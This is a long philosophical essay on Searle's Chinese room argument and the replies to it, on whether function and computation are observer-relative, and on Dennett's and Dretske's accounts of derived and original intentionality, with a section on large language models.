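1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. It is hard to deny that the man understands no Chinese, since he cannot tell whether the symbols concern hamburgers or hurricanes. A better program would not help, because he could follow that one too without understanding Chinese.

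Searle gives a more general version in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. He argues that programs have only a syntax, or rules for handling symbols by shape, while minds have a semantics, or contents. Syntax is not enough for semantics, which he calls a simple logical truth, so no program is enough for a mind. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of notes on the argument, supports the claim about syntax on the grounds that the same system of symbols can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. A column of figures, for example, might record rainfall or the price of wheat. This is a good reason to think that the shapes of symbols don't fix their meaning, but less clearly a reason to think that a running machine can't fix it, since a running machine also has causes and effects.

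### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of what runs the program, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. The reply is therefore an objection to premise 2.

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics respond that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to say the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers, and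 the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

Having the man memorize the rules does restore premise 2 against the reply's first challenge. But Searle's further step, that nothing in the man understands Chinese because he doesn't, is weak. A woman may have no idea how much sugar is in her blood, although her pancreas responds to it precisely. Responding to sugar isn't understanding, but it shows that part of a person can do something the person can't report. And if insisting that the subsystem understands begs the question, so does insisting that it has nothing but squiggles. So the room is strong evidence that good answers don't prove understanding, and weaker evidence that the system lacks it.

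Searle also objects that the systems reply would mean the stomach, heart and liver all understand things. At some level of description, the stomach too processes information and runs any number of programs. Searle rejects the answer that stomachs take in food rather than questions, because he thinks the Chinese carries no more information for the man in the room than food does. Only the programmers treat the Chinese as information, and they could treat food the same way.

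The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and movable arms and legs. It challenges none of the numbered premises. Searle points out that adding causal relations with the world to the program tacitly concedes his conclusion. But to move from programs to working machines, he needs the claim that the symbols inside a computer have only a syntax, and the reply denies this. For example, a symbol that the camera produces whenever a cat walks past might be about cats.

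Searle answers by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by their shapes. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and program.

This answer is less convincing than the one about memorizing. The man's ignorance would matter if a symbol could be about cats only when whoever handles it knows that it is. Nobody applies that requirement to the brain, where the cells that pass along signals from the eye know nothing about cats. On a causal or teleosemantic theory, the symbol gets its content from its connection with cats or from its function, and the man's ignorance affects neither. Searle would need an argument against those theories, and the thought experiment doesn't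 provide one.

Another reply is that a computer would understand Chinese if it simulated the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. This challenges the general claim that syntax is not enough, since such a program seems most likely to refute it. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, or junction between nerve cells. He thinks that the man, the pipes and the two combined would all fail to understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to cause thoughts. This answer won't persuade anyone who was unconvinced by his answer to the systems reply.

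### What Searle concludes about machines

Searle says that a machine can obviously think, since we are such machines, though people often summarize his argument as a proof that machines can't. He thinks an artificial machine could think too if it duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps with a chemistry quite unlike ours. He even allows that a digital computer could think, in the trivial sense that a brain can be described as one. He denies only that something could think solely because it runs the right program.

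Searle holds that brains cause intentionality through their biology, much as mammary glands produce milk. Anything else that produces intentionality must therefore have causal powers equal to the brain's, though it need not have neurons. Martians, for example, might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different material. Searle compares this to whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll, a question only experiments could answer.

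The argument about programs therefore doesn't show that any particular computer lacks understanding. A chip might happen to have the right powers, although they wouldn't come from its program. Searle says that stones, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff", but he gives no argument for this beyond the thought experiments. He also doesn't say what the brain's relevant powers are, so nobody could examine a machine to find out whether it has them.

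Searle also argues that simulating a thing does not produce it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison works only if understanding is like rain in this respect. It might instead be like addition, since simulating a sum seems to be a way of doing it. Searle denies that computers even add. He says that a computer that types "4" after "2 plus 2 equals" has no idea that "4" means four, and that this is arithmetic only to the people who read the screen.

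### Why people say that the door knows

Anyone who denies that machines have thoughts must explain why people so readily talk as if they do. In Searle's examples, people say that a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, and that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle argues that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so we find it natural to describe them in mental terms. We want the door to open when somebody is there, and it does what a porter with that aim would do, so we describe it as we would describe the porter.

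On Searle's account, saying that the door knows something makes sense because of what people want the door for. Explanation by purpose therefore replaces the ascription of beliefs, which is the reverse of what the intentional stance seemed to offer. If a passing dog sets off the café door, somebody may say that the door thought the dog was a customer. This counts as a "mistake" because the owner wanted a door for customers. A full explanation would mention the owner's wishes and the photoelectric cell, and it could leave out the door's knowledge and lose only convenience.

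Searle's explanation fits doors better than it fits chess programs. An opponent who says that the program thinks he will attack isn't using it as an extension of his own purposes, since it is designed to beat him. Searle could answer that it extends the programmer's purposes, but the opponent may know nothing about her. He ascribes the thought to the program because he can't otherwise anticipate its moves. Searle gives two reasons for ascribing mental states to apes and dogs. The first is that we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and the second is that they have eyes, noses and skin and seem to be made of the same kind of stuff as we are. Only the first reason applies to the chess program.

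Searle agrees with Dennett to a surprising extent about a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. He says it would be rational, and indeed irresistible, to ascribe intentionality to the robot as long as we knew nothing more about it. But we would withdraw the ascription if we learned that a formal program accounted for all its behaviour. Searle therefore treats successful prediction as evidence of an inner cause, which better evidence can override. Dennett thinks there is no further fact, beyond the success of the predictions, for better evidence to reveal.

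The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle asks readers to consider what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, ones that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He then asserts, openly offering no argument, that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. Someone who agrees with Dennett that belief comes in degrees, with the thermostat near the bottom, won't find that very persuasive.

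### Functions as assigned by observers

If a door's knowledge reduces to its purpose, we need to know where the purpose comes from. Searle answers this in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which Kroes (2003) sets out and criticizes in *Screwdriver Philosophy*. Some features of a screwdriver, such as its mass and its being made of wood and metal, would exist even if there were no minds. But it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Being a screwdriver is therefore observer-relative, just as being a five-dollar bill is. It is still not a matter of opinion, because anyone can check that the object is a screwdriver, although that fact would not exist without people.

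Searle extends this to every function, including biological ones. He argues that nature contains the causes and effects, and we add the functions. Bolender, in *Real Algorithms*, quotes his example of the heart. Searle says we call pumping the heart's function, and not thumping or pulling on the moon by gravity, because we take it for granted that life and survival are valuable. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God with thumping noises, thumping would be the heart's function, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If we valued death above all, we would say that a function of cancer is to hasten it.

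The argument is that calling an effect a function implies that it serves some value, and values exist only relative to minds, so functions do too. According to Kroes, Searle links functions to values partly because a thing with a function is supposed to produce a certain effect, even if it malfunctions and never does. Causes alone don't seem to determine what is supposed to happen.

A defender of the selection account would reply that the thumping example shows only that our interest in an effect depends on our values, which is easier to accept than the claim that the effect's function does. People who worshipped thumping would take more interest in it and might call quiet hearts diseased, but hearts would still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Likewise, valuing death would not make it true that tumours exist because they killed earlier patients.

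In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) also appeals to Darwin, contrasting two explanations of why a plant turns its leaves towards the sun. In the tradition of Aristotle, the plant's goal of surviving explains the turning. After Darwin, biologists explain it at two levels. The plant secretes varying amounts of auxin, a growth hormone, which turns the leaves, and plants that turn their leaves are more likely to survive than plants that don't. Survival is still part of the explanation, but as "just something that happens", in Searle's words, rather than as something the plant aims at.

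Everyone in this debate accepts the facts about auxin and survival, and defenders of the selection account rely on them too. They think Darwin explained how leaves can be for something without anyone having a goal, whereas Searle thinks Darwin showed that leaves are not for anything. Which reading is right depends on whether being for something requires a value, and Darwin's theory doesn't settle that. Searle's appeal to Darwin therefore depends on his argument about hearts and doesn't add much to it.

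In Searle's view, people's beliefs and desires are original, and the functions of hearts, screwdrivers and computers all depend on them. He could therefore accept a definition of a machine's purpose in terms of the beliefs and desires of its makers, users or observers, but he cannot accept one in terms of the machine's own. His position also requires that human thoughts not get their aboutness from the functions of brain mechanisms, because those functions would themselves depend on thoughts, making the account circular. That is one reason it matters to him that the brain should produce intentionality by its chemistry.

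### The coin and the screwdriver

Kroes tests Searle's theory on tools, where it should work best. Searle says that we have no deep doubts about whether something is really a screwdriver, because its physical features enable it to work as one. But a coin's physical features also enable it to turn a screw. Searle says in a footnote that coins definitely aren't screwdrivers, and Kroes argues that Searle cannot explain why.

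Searle's theory doesn't distinguish a proper function from an accidental one, because he mentions use, manufacture and regard without ranking them. A coin works as a screwdriver only in some situations, but so does a carpenter's screwdriver, which is useless for repairing a tiny mechanism. Use doesn't distinguish them either, because people do use coins as screwdrivers. The natural suggestion is that the coin's designers meant it to be money, but Kroes asks why their intentions should count for more than those of the person holding it. The iron that somebody buys as a doorstop raises the same difficulty.

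Kroes then considers whether minds are needed at all, and agrees that they have an important part in the functions of tools. If an object were a screwdriver whenever its structure enabled it to drive screws, calling it a screwdriver would just redescribe its structure, without reference to anyone's purposes. But wear and damage can make a good screwdriver a bad one, and eventually it stops being a screwdriver. Where it lies on this scale depends on whether it works well enough, which is a judgement about somebody's goals. Kroes still doubts that Searle's approach can provide sufficient conditions for having a function.

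Searle could borrow a solution from the selection account. Manufacturers keep producing screwdrivers because screwdrivers drive screws, and mints keep producing coins because people pay with them. A coin's proper function would then depend on why people keep making coins, and it wouldn't change when someone used a coin on a loose screw. Artefacts' functions would still depend on human beliefs and desires, as Searle wants. But a type's history would determine its function, and once he accepts that for coins, he needs a better reason to reject it for hearts than that nobody meant hearts to pump.

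### Is computation in the machine?

In 1980 Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that this gives them understanding. By 1990 he thought he had conceded too much. His Chinese room argument was meant to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now also argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, so something is a computer only relative to someone who treats it as one.

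Computer scientists define computation in terms of operations on 0s and 1s, but the 0s and 1s in a computer are physical states that people treat as digits. Searle cites an example from Ned Block, in which engineers let 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits. Suppose a circuit puts out 7 volts when both of its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. The voltages alone don't determine whether it computes "and" or "or". If 7 volts stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes "and". If 7 volts stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same circuit computes "or".

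A computer can be made of almost anything, including water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats that pull at leashes when they see a mouse. Defenders of the computer model of the mind compare this to making a carburettor from brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so only some materials work, whereas a computer only needs states to which somebody can assign digits. He concludes that everything is a computer by the textbook definition. The wall behind him, he says, is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure.

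The wall is the most famous part of the argument and the easiest to resist. Endicott reports a referee's distinction between having states that match a program and running it. Running a program requires the right causal interactions between the device and a physical store of the program, which the wall lacks. Searle grants that a stricter definition with such causal conditions could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks the difficulty would remain, because even a sequence of states with the right causes computes something only under an interpretation. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until somebody sat on them or regarded them as seats. The two-way circuit supports him, since its causal structure is definite but does not settle whether it computes "and" or "or".

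One exception is a person who consciously does long division. She follows the rules, and this explains what she writes. Searle says a calculator doesn't literally follow rules, though its makers designed it to behave as if it did. He compares explaining a computer's behaviour by its program to explaining that a book begins with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. The explanation is fine, but it works by referring to the author. So on his view, even the programmer's explanation of the castling refers to people's intentions, and the only other thing to mention is the circuitry.

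Dennett thought that a scientist who assumes intelligence in an explanation could later remove that assumption by breaking the intelligent process into ever simpler ones. A machine multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, adds by operating on binary digits, and at the lowest level only swaps 0s and 1s, which needs no understanding. Searle answers that the lowest level needs an interpreter as much as the top does, because without one there are no 0s and 1s. He says that overlooking this is a mistake that runs all through cognitive science. In a letter to The New York Review of Books he was a little more cautious and allowed that someone might yet give a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers.

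Bolender offers such a sense by proposing that a process really follows an algorithm, meaning a series of steps towards a result, only if one of its functions is to produce the result. The heart follows an algorithm for pumping blood, since pumping is its function, but not one for making thumping sounds. He agrees that any process, such as a stone rolling down a mountain, behaves as though it were following some algorithm.

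Searle anticipated this move and would reply that functions are themselves observer-relative. Bolender accepts that this is true of functions in the ordinary sense, because of a case from Bedau. Some clay crystals tend to dam streams. When the resulting pools dry out, the wind carries clay dust to other streams, where more crystals of the same kind form. The feature that causes the damming spreads because it has this effect, yet it seems odd to say that the feature has a function, presumably because damming the stream does the clay no good. Bolender concludes that the ordinary concept of function includes a value, and that science should replace it with one that doesn't. In his new sense, which he takes from Wright, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. The heart still has a function in this sense, but lightning doesn't have the function of producing thunder. The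 crystals also qualify, which Bolender accepts as a consequence of using a technical term.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that functions depend on values, since "humans have hearts because hearts circulated their ancestors' blood" explains as much as the ordinary statement does. But it gives up the idea that something has gone wrong when a thing fails to perform its function, as Bolender acknowledges. He also admits that computing requires symbols with content as well as an algorithm, and that he hasn't shown how content could be intrinsic. Even if the circuit is there because of what it does, somebody still has to decide whether 7 volts means 1 or 0, or explain how it could mean one of them without anyone assigning that meaning.

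### The room and language models

Schank's colleagues gave their program its knowledge of restaurants, whereas a large language model learns from enormous quantities of text. Searle's 1980 argument applies to both, because a man could in principle do a model's calculations on paper. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100 billion stored numbers once for every word it produces. At one multiplication a second, the man would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single word, and he would learn no Chinese by doing it. But Searle's answer to the systems reply now requires us to imagine someone who has memorized all those numbers, and we have little reason to trust our intuitions about what goes on inside such a person.

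Much recent writing traces newer arguments back to the Chinese room. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces Searle's influence to Stevan Harnad, who compared a system whose symbols are connected only to each other with someone learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It then moves to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test, in which an octopus learns to imitate messages passing through an undersea cable without having seen what they are about. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) counts the octopus test as a reformulation of the room, along with Bender's story about the National Library of Thailand. As *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) retells that story, somebody who doesn't know even the Thai alphabet has to learn the language while shut in a library of Thai books.

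Harnad, Bender and Koller, whose arguments descend from Searle's, object to learning from words alone, so their objection weakens if a model also has cameras and a body to act with. Searle considered that addition in his discussion of the robot and said it makes no difference. This disagreement matters for current systems, because someone who denies that a text-only model understands language doesn't have to agree with Searle about a robot that the same kind of model controls.

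*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) defends a conclusion close to Searle's. It holds that a language model's outputs have derived but not intrinsic intentionality, and that without intrinsic intentionality there is no basis for treating the model as the author of its outputs or as responsible for them. Its main reason is that models lack grounding in sensory and bodily interaction with the world. It argues that images and other inputs don't change this conclusion, because the outputs still mostly reflect statistical associations inside the model. This appeal to grounding is closer to Harnad's argument than to Searle's. If models lack intrinsic meaning because they lack interaction with the world, then enough interaction should supply it, as the robot reply claims.

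*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further than Searle needed to. It argues that words have meaning only when whoever produces them has suitable intentions, even if these are implicit and the speaker couldn't put them into words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had suggested that such lightweight intentions might be enough, and saw no clear argument that models can't have them. The paper argues that models can't have even these. But the board outside the café has no intentions, and it is still about drinks because people use it to tell customers about them. Searle located a computer's apparent intentionality in the people who program it and interpret its output, which at least leaves room for the output to have a derived meaning.

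Whether to use metaphors like the knowing door is also a practical question for journals. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing papers to remove language that treats AI as human. It attributes such measures to a widespread belief that language models are too different from people for any human description to fit. On some accounts it reviews, whether a language model understands depends on whether it has adequate internal representations and a model of the world, which researchers can investigate by looking inside. Searle would have said that a pattern inside the machine represents the world only for whoever reads it that way. That reply needs his argument about computation, since the Chinese room argument alone doesn't address what researchers might find.

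Behaviour hasn't settled the matter either. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* cites writers who, against Bender, see real understanding in larger models' ability to reason about physical objects they have never observed. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?*, which appeared soon after Searle's death in September 2025, uses his Chinese room to contrast what AI does with human thought. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports O'Connor's conclusion that behavioural evidence alone cannot show whether a language model is a fellow participant in our uses of language. Searle would have welcomed that conclusion, but it leaves it equally open that the models do understand.

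*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the most direct recent attack on Searle's case. It argues that his premise that syntax is not enough for semantics fails wherever there is a specifiable right answer. It identifies intentionality with the existence of a mathematical function that others can recover from a system's outputs and whose outputs competent judges find correct. On this account, current language models have intentionality, and it makes no difference whether silicon or living tissue carries out the function. But if a system has aboutness because interrogators find its answers correct, then it has aboutness relative to those interrogators, which Searle never denied.

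*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* offers its definition as an alternative to Searle's framing and doesn't claim to refute him on his own terms. But it applies the definition to people as well as machines, and so rejects the distinction between original and derived aboutness for both. This is close to Dennett's reply that human aboutness is derived too. If that reply succeeds, the hiker's thirst and the board outside the café differ much less than Searle supposed.

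## Whether human aboutness is derived too

Dennett set out this reply in a 1987 essay, which grew out of a conversation with Fodor about how a state can misrepresent something. Dennett had suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor immediately answered that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived aboutness. Dennett had thought Fodor agreed with him on this point. He concluded that many philosophers who disagreed with Searle about much else still shared Searle's belief that people have a kind of aboutness no vending machine could have.

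### A coin detector moves to Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device for accepting quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. The device usually works, but some metal discs also put it into state Q, and it occasionally rejects a genuine quarter. The owners call these mistakes. Purely as a mechanism, though, the device detects quarters-or-discs just as reliably as ever. According to Dennett, it is a quarter detector only because the people who design, build and own it want it to detect quarters.

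Then somebody ships the device to Panama, where the coin is the quarter-balboa. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so a person can tell the two coins apart by the stamping, but a standard vending machine can't. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is an error. The same physical state now means something else, although nothing inside the device has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has a similar case. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, so people can use it to measure either.

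Dennett also asks what the device's first acceptance of a coin in Panama means. He agrees with Millikan that this depends on why the device is there. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise picked it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it detects one correctly on its first day. This is true even if nobody reset its counter, which stood at 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States. The coin does not continue the old series, and the device is not mistaking a balboa for a quarter out of habit. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones are about quarter-balboas only after somebody notices that it is useful and starts using it.

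Dennett's opponents can accept all of this, because they think talk of what a vending machine "perceives" is only a metaphor. They disagree with him about Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose somebody moves Jones to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses, and only a trained biologist could tell the two animals apart. When a schmorse trots past, Jones either believes wrongly that he sees a horse or rightly that he sees a schmorse. The opponents say there is a fact about which of these he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks the rules for interpreting Jones are the same as those for interpreting the coin detector.

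### The robot that protects a sleeper

To make this more believable, Dennett asks us to imagine a woman who wants to see the 25th century. She can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401, and she can't rely on her distant descendants to look after it. She could install the capsule in a fixed building with a good supply of water and sunlight, but the building couldn't move if somebody decided to put a road through it. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around. Dennett points out that this is roughly the difference between plants and animals.

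The robot will need abilities that the coin detector lacks. Since the woman will be unconscious, it has to make its own plans. It must find energy and avoid danger, and because other sleepers may have robots too, it must work out when to compete with those robots and when to ally with them. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may be bad for her. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon her. It will also need to monitor its own states, so it will be able to report what it takes them to mean.

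Someone who believes that artefacts have only derived aboutness must say the same of this robot. But Dennett then cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Our genes can't act quickly or intelligently for themselves, any more than the sleeper can. We are to them as the robot is to her, and like the robot we can form goals that don't serve them. The argument can run as follows:

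1. An artefact has only derived aboutness, however sophisticated it is.
2. People are in effect artefacts, designed by natural selection.
3. So people have only derived aboutness.

Dennett didn't claim that this would refute his opponents. Someone who is certain that people have original aboutness can start from that belief and use the second premise to conclude that some artefacts have it too. But she then needs another reason to deny it to the robot.

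### Cases with no settled answer

Dennett draws a further conclusion that his opponents like even less. An engineer can often tell us what a part of her machine is for, but there is no such testimony about what natural selection produced. Dennett holds that when two accounts of what an organ or a brain state is for are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. He thinks that what a state means depends on what it is for, so he also holds that there is no fact about which of two equally well-supported accounts of its meaning is right.

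One of Dennett's examples comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Before people built symmetrical structures such as churches and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. Braitenberg therefore suggested that the circuit's signal means, roughly, "somebody is looking at you". A more cautious theorist would say that it means only that there is symmetry on the retina. Dennett prefers Braitenberg's reading because it explains why the circuit is worth having, but he doesn't think anything fixes the signal's meaning more precisely, for example as "predator" rather than "predator, rival or mate".

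Dennett makes the same claim about human language. A tribe might use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, and all the glug they have ever met might be methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug too. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past or present behaviour determines whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that family. He thinks there is nothing for them or the visitor to discover, though they will have to choose a meaning once they have learned some chemistry.

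This is convincing about glug, but the word was unsettled only between two closely related gases, and it certainly never meant birds. Dennett's examples show that meaning can be precise only up to a point, but they don't show that there are no facts about what people mean.

Another worry is that people seem to know what they mean. The American philosopher Saul Kripke, in discussing Wittgenstein, voiced the thought that it would be bizarre if someone who says "plus" had only indirect access to whether she means addition. Dennett is willing to give up the idea that people have this authority over what they mean. The coin detector's state changed its meaning without any change inside the device, and he thinks the same could in principle happen to our thoughts.

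None of this really follows from the claim that our aboutness is derived. The words "Cold drinks" on a café's board have a derived but definite meaning, because somebody wrote them to say that the café sells cold drinks. If our thoughts are sometimes less definite, it is because they had no author. However, Dennett imagines somebody who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces a hopeless watch that is an excellent paperweight, and he denies that the maker's plan settles what the thing is. That is sensible for paperweights, but it makes the first premise of his argument harder to state, because an artefact's aboutness then can't come simply from what its makers intended.

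### Artefacts that learn

Searle doesn't need to accept the first premise. He objects to the robot because it merely runs a program, not because somebody built it. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, quotes a thought experiment of Searle's that confirms this, in which doctors gradually replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. Searle calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that her thoughts and memories would continue unchanged, but he grants that it is logically possible. So the argument works best against someone who thinks being an artefact is itself the obstacle.

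Dretske rejects the premise for a different reason: some artefacts can learn. In Stephen Stich's summary of Dretske's theory, an inner state C at first indicates that some condition F holds, but has no effect on what the creature does. Through conditioning, C comes to cause a movement because it indicates F. From then on, C has the function of indicating F, so it represents F. Since it also helps to shape behaviour, it is a belief, or at least the beginnings of one. Stich calls the theory "ingenious, plausible and disarmingly simple", but says that it must also explain how such a state can misrepresent.

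Suppose the sleeper's robot has a camera that goes into state C when there is a charging socket ahead. The robot starts by moving at random. When it happens to roll forward while in state C, its battery fills, and its learning mechanism strengthens the connection between C and rolling forward. Eventually C makes it roll forward. The woman who built it never decided that C should stand for sockets, and she may not even know that C exists. Dretske would therefore say that C's function is the robot's own. He told Dennett that we could in principle build an artefact that acquired original aboutness, but not one that had it from the start.

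On Dretske's theory, C can be mistaken only after it has acquired its function, so learning has to stop at some point. In one of his two objections, Fodor asked what marks that point. For people, who go on learning all their lives, any such point seems arbitrary. It is less arbitrary for a machine, because an engineer can switch its learning off.

His other objection applies even if somebody does blow a whistle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a teacher trains a student to recognize dogs. Just after the training ends, the student sees a fox, which causes the same state in her that dogs did. Dretske wants to call this a mistake. But the fox would have caused the same state if she had seen it a little earlier, during training. So we could equally say that she learned to recognize dogs-or-foxes and is right about the fox. We could reply that the teacher meant her to learn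 about dogs, but then the state's aboutness would come from the teacher's intentions, which is what Dretske was trying to avoid. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, likewise argues that the appeal to learning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

The robot example gives a partial answer. The robot might roll towards a painting of a socket, and it would have done so during training too. But the painting wouldn't have filled its battery, so the learning mechanism wouldn't have strengthened the connection. Real sockets, rather than painted ones, therefore explain why C now makes the robot move, even if it never met a painted one while learning, and this distinction doesn't depend on a teacher's intention.

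This answer gives up part of Dretske's theory, because C no longer has to guarantee that a socket is present while the robot is learning. It also brings his view much closer to that of Millikan, who explained a beaver's splash by the dives that had saved other beavers. And the robot's builder still has some influence, since C gets its new function from a standard of success she set when she designed the mechanism to strengthen whatever fills the battery. But if natural selection explains why people find food rewarding, her influence is hardly a reason to treat the robot differently from us.

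Dennett objects that Dretske has no reason to stop at learning. If trial and error within a lifetime can give a state its function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes competitors for food, although it has had no chance to learn this and presumably doesn't know why it does it. Dretske accepted that his theory rules out innate concepts and beliefs. This seems too strict for cuckoos, but learning must play a large part in human concepts and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if natural selection had shaped our representations one by one, we would have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars.

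So the first premise is plausible for the coin detector, which learns nothing, and doubtful for a robot that does.

### What natural selection has to pass on

Searle mainly disputes the second premise. A board outside a café gets its aboutness from people, whose thoughts are already about things, but natural selection has no thoughts or aims. Searle reads Darwin as having removed purpose from nature, and he denies that selection has any purposes to pass on. He adds that beliefs are subject to standards such as truth and consistency, and that blind causes can't supply standards.

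Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He raises the problem of how our literal aboutness could depend on something that has aboutness only metaphorically, and answers that selection responds to reasons without representing them. For example, hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a sound.

Dennett supports this with the test of swapping names. Biochemists say that certain enzymes correct errors in the building of proteins. The enzymes don't know that anything is an error, but they spread because what they removed were errors. If the same molecules also happened to be the heaviest in the cell, it would still be false that the enzymes spread because they removed heavy molecules. Dennett takes this as a sign that selection itself has a kind of intentionality. The sign is weak, because the explanation of heart failure in mammals was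 also sensitive to swapping names, and heart failure isn't about anything.

In his 1993 review, Dennett replies to Searle's claim that even hearts have no functions beyond the ones we assign. If that were true, only artefacts would really have functions, so an eagle's wings would not be for flying as an aeroplane's are. A biologist who called the eagle's wings adaptations for flight would be no closer to the truth than one who called them racks for displaying feathers. This is a strong argument for biological functions, but it doesn't show that natural selection has any aboutness to pass on, and teleosemantic theories don't need natural selection to have any.

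Searle makes a relevant argument about sociobiology, though for another purpose. The biologist E. O. Wilson explained the incest taboo by the advantage of mixing genes and by the lack of desire between people who grow up together. Searle objects that "mixing the genes is useful" does not give us "incest is evil". Someone who believes that incest is evil is thinking about right and wrong, and may never have heard of genes. So even if natural selection helps determine what we think about, our thoughts don't get their meaning from it in the way a sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it.

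Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, objects that Dennett conflates two ways of being derived. Our states may come from our genes by evolution, but a sentence gets its meaning because people assign it one. The step from genes to people is therefore a different kind of derivation from the step from people to machines. This is right, and it reveals an ambiguity in the word "artefact". The first premise is plausible only for things to which minds have assigned jobs or meanings, while the second is true only if the word also covers things that no mind made. So the argument doesn't show that our aboutness is derived in the way a sentence's is.

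But Jafarov's distinction doesn't settle what to say about the robot. He compares artefacts to sentences because people give tasks to both. The sleeper gave the robot a single task, to keep her alive. She never imagined the dried-up river that the robot plans to cross in 2250, so she assigned no meaning to that plan.

### Having aboutness, wherever it came from

People's thoughts could owe their aboutness to natural selection and still have it in their own right, because where a thing got a feature is a separate question from whether it has that feature now. A knife, for example, gets its edge from a grinder and stays sharp after the grinding is over.

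The café's board differs from the knife because its meaning depends on how people go on using English. If English speakers came to use "cold" to mean "free", someone who put up a board with the same words would be promising free drinks. Likewise, new owners with a new currency changed what the coin detector's state was about. This suggests asking whether a system's states would be about something different if other people's purposes changed but the system didn't.

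Suppose the sleeper and everyone else who knew about the robot are dead by 2150. The robot still has a map that shows a spring to the north. If the spring has dried up, the map is wrong, and the robot will find no water there. No one could make the map about something else by changing their mind. By this test the robot is closer to us than to the coin detector. But passing the test is a matter of degree, and people don't pass it perfectly either, because, as Burge has argued, even our thoughts depend partly on the physical and social world around us.

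Searle would answer that the map is about a spring only to someone who reads it as a map, and that inside the robot there are only voltages. He thinks consciousness makes the difference, because an unconscious state is a genuine belief only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. This is a condition on having aboutness, so it does not directly matter whether engineers or natural selection produced the state.

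Dennett finds this condition unworkable. He imagines scientists who discover states in a spider's nervous system that track where the fly is in the web and which route to it is best. Under the condition, they would have to find out whether the spider is conscious before they could say that any of its states represents the fly. Searle thinks that a system is either conscious or not, but he admits that he has no idea whether grasshoppers or snails are. This makes the condition very inconvenient but doesn't refute it, because a difference can be real and hard to detect.

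Derived aboutness can still be genuine, and even Searle treats the board's aboutness as real. Dennett says that human aboutness is both real and derived, like that of a shopping list on paper. If he means only that it came about through natural selection, most of his opponents could agree without changing their position. To show that a thought depends on something outside the thinker, as a shopping list depends on its reader, he needs more than his account of genes. Also, if nothing has original aboutness, ours has nothing to derive from, which may be why he says that natural selection has the best claim to original aboutness.

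### What follows for machines

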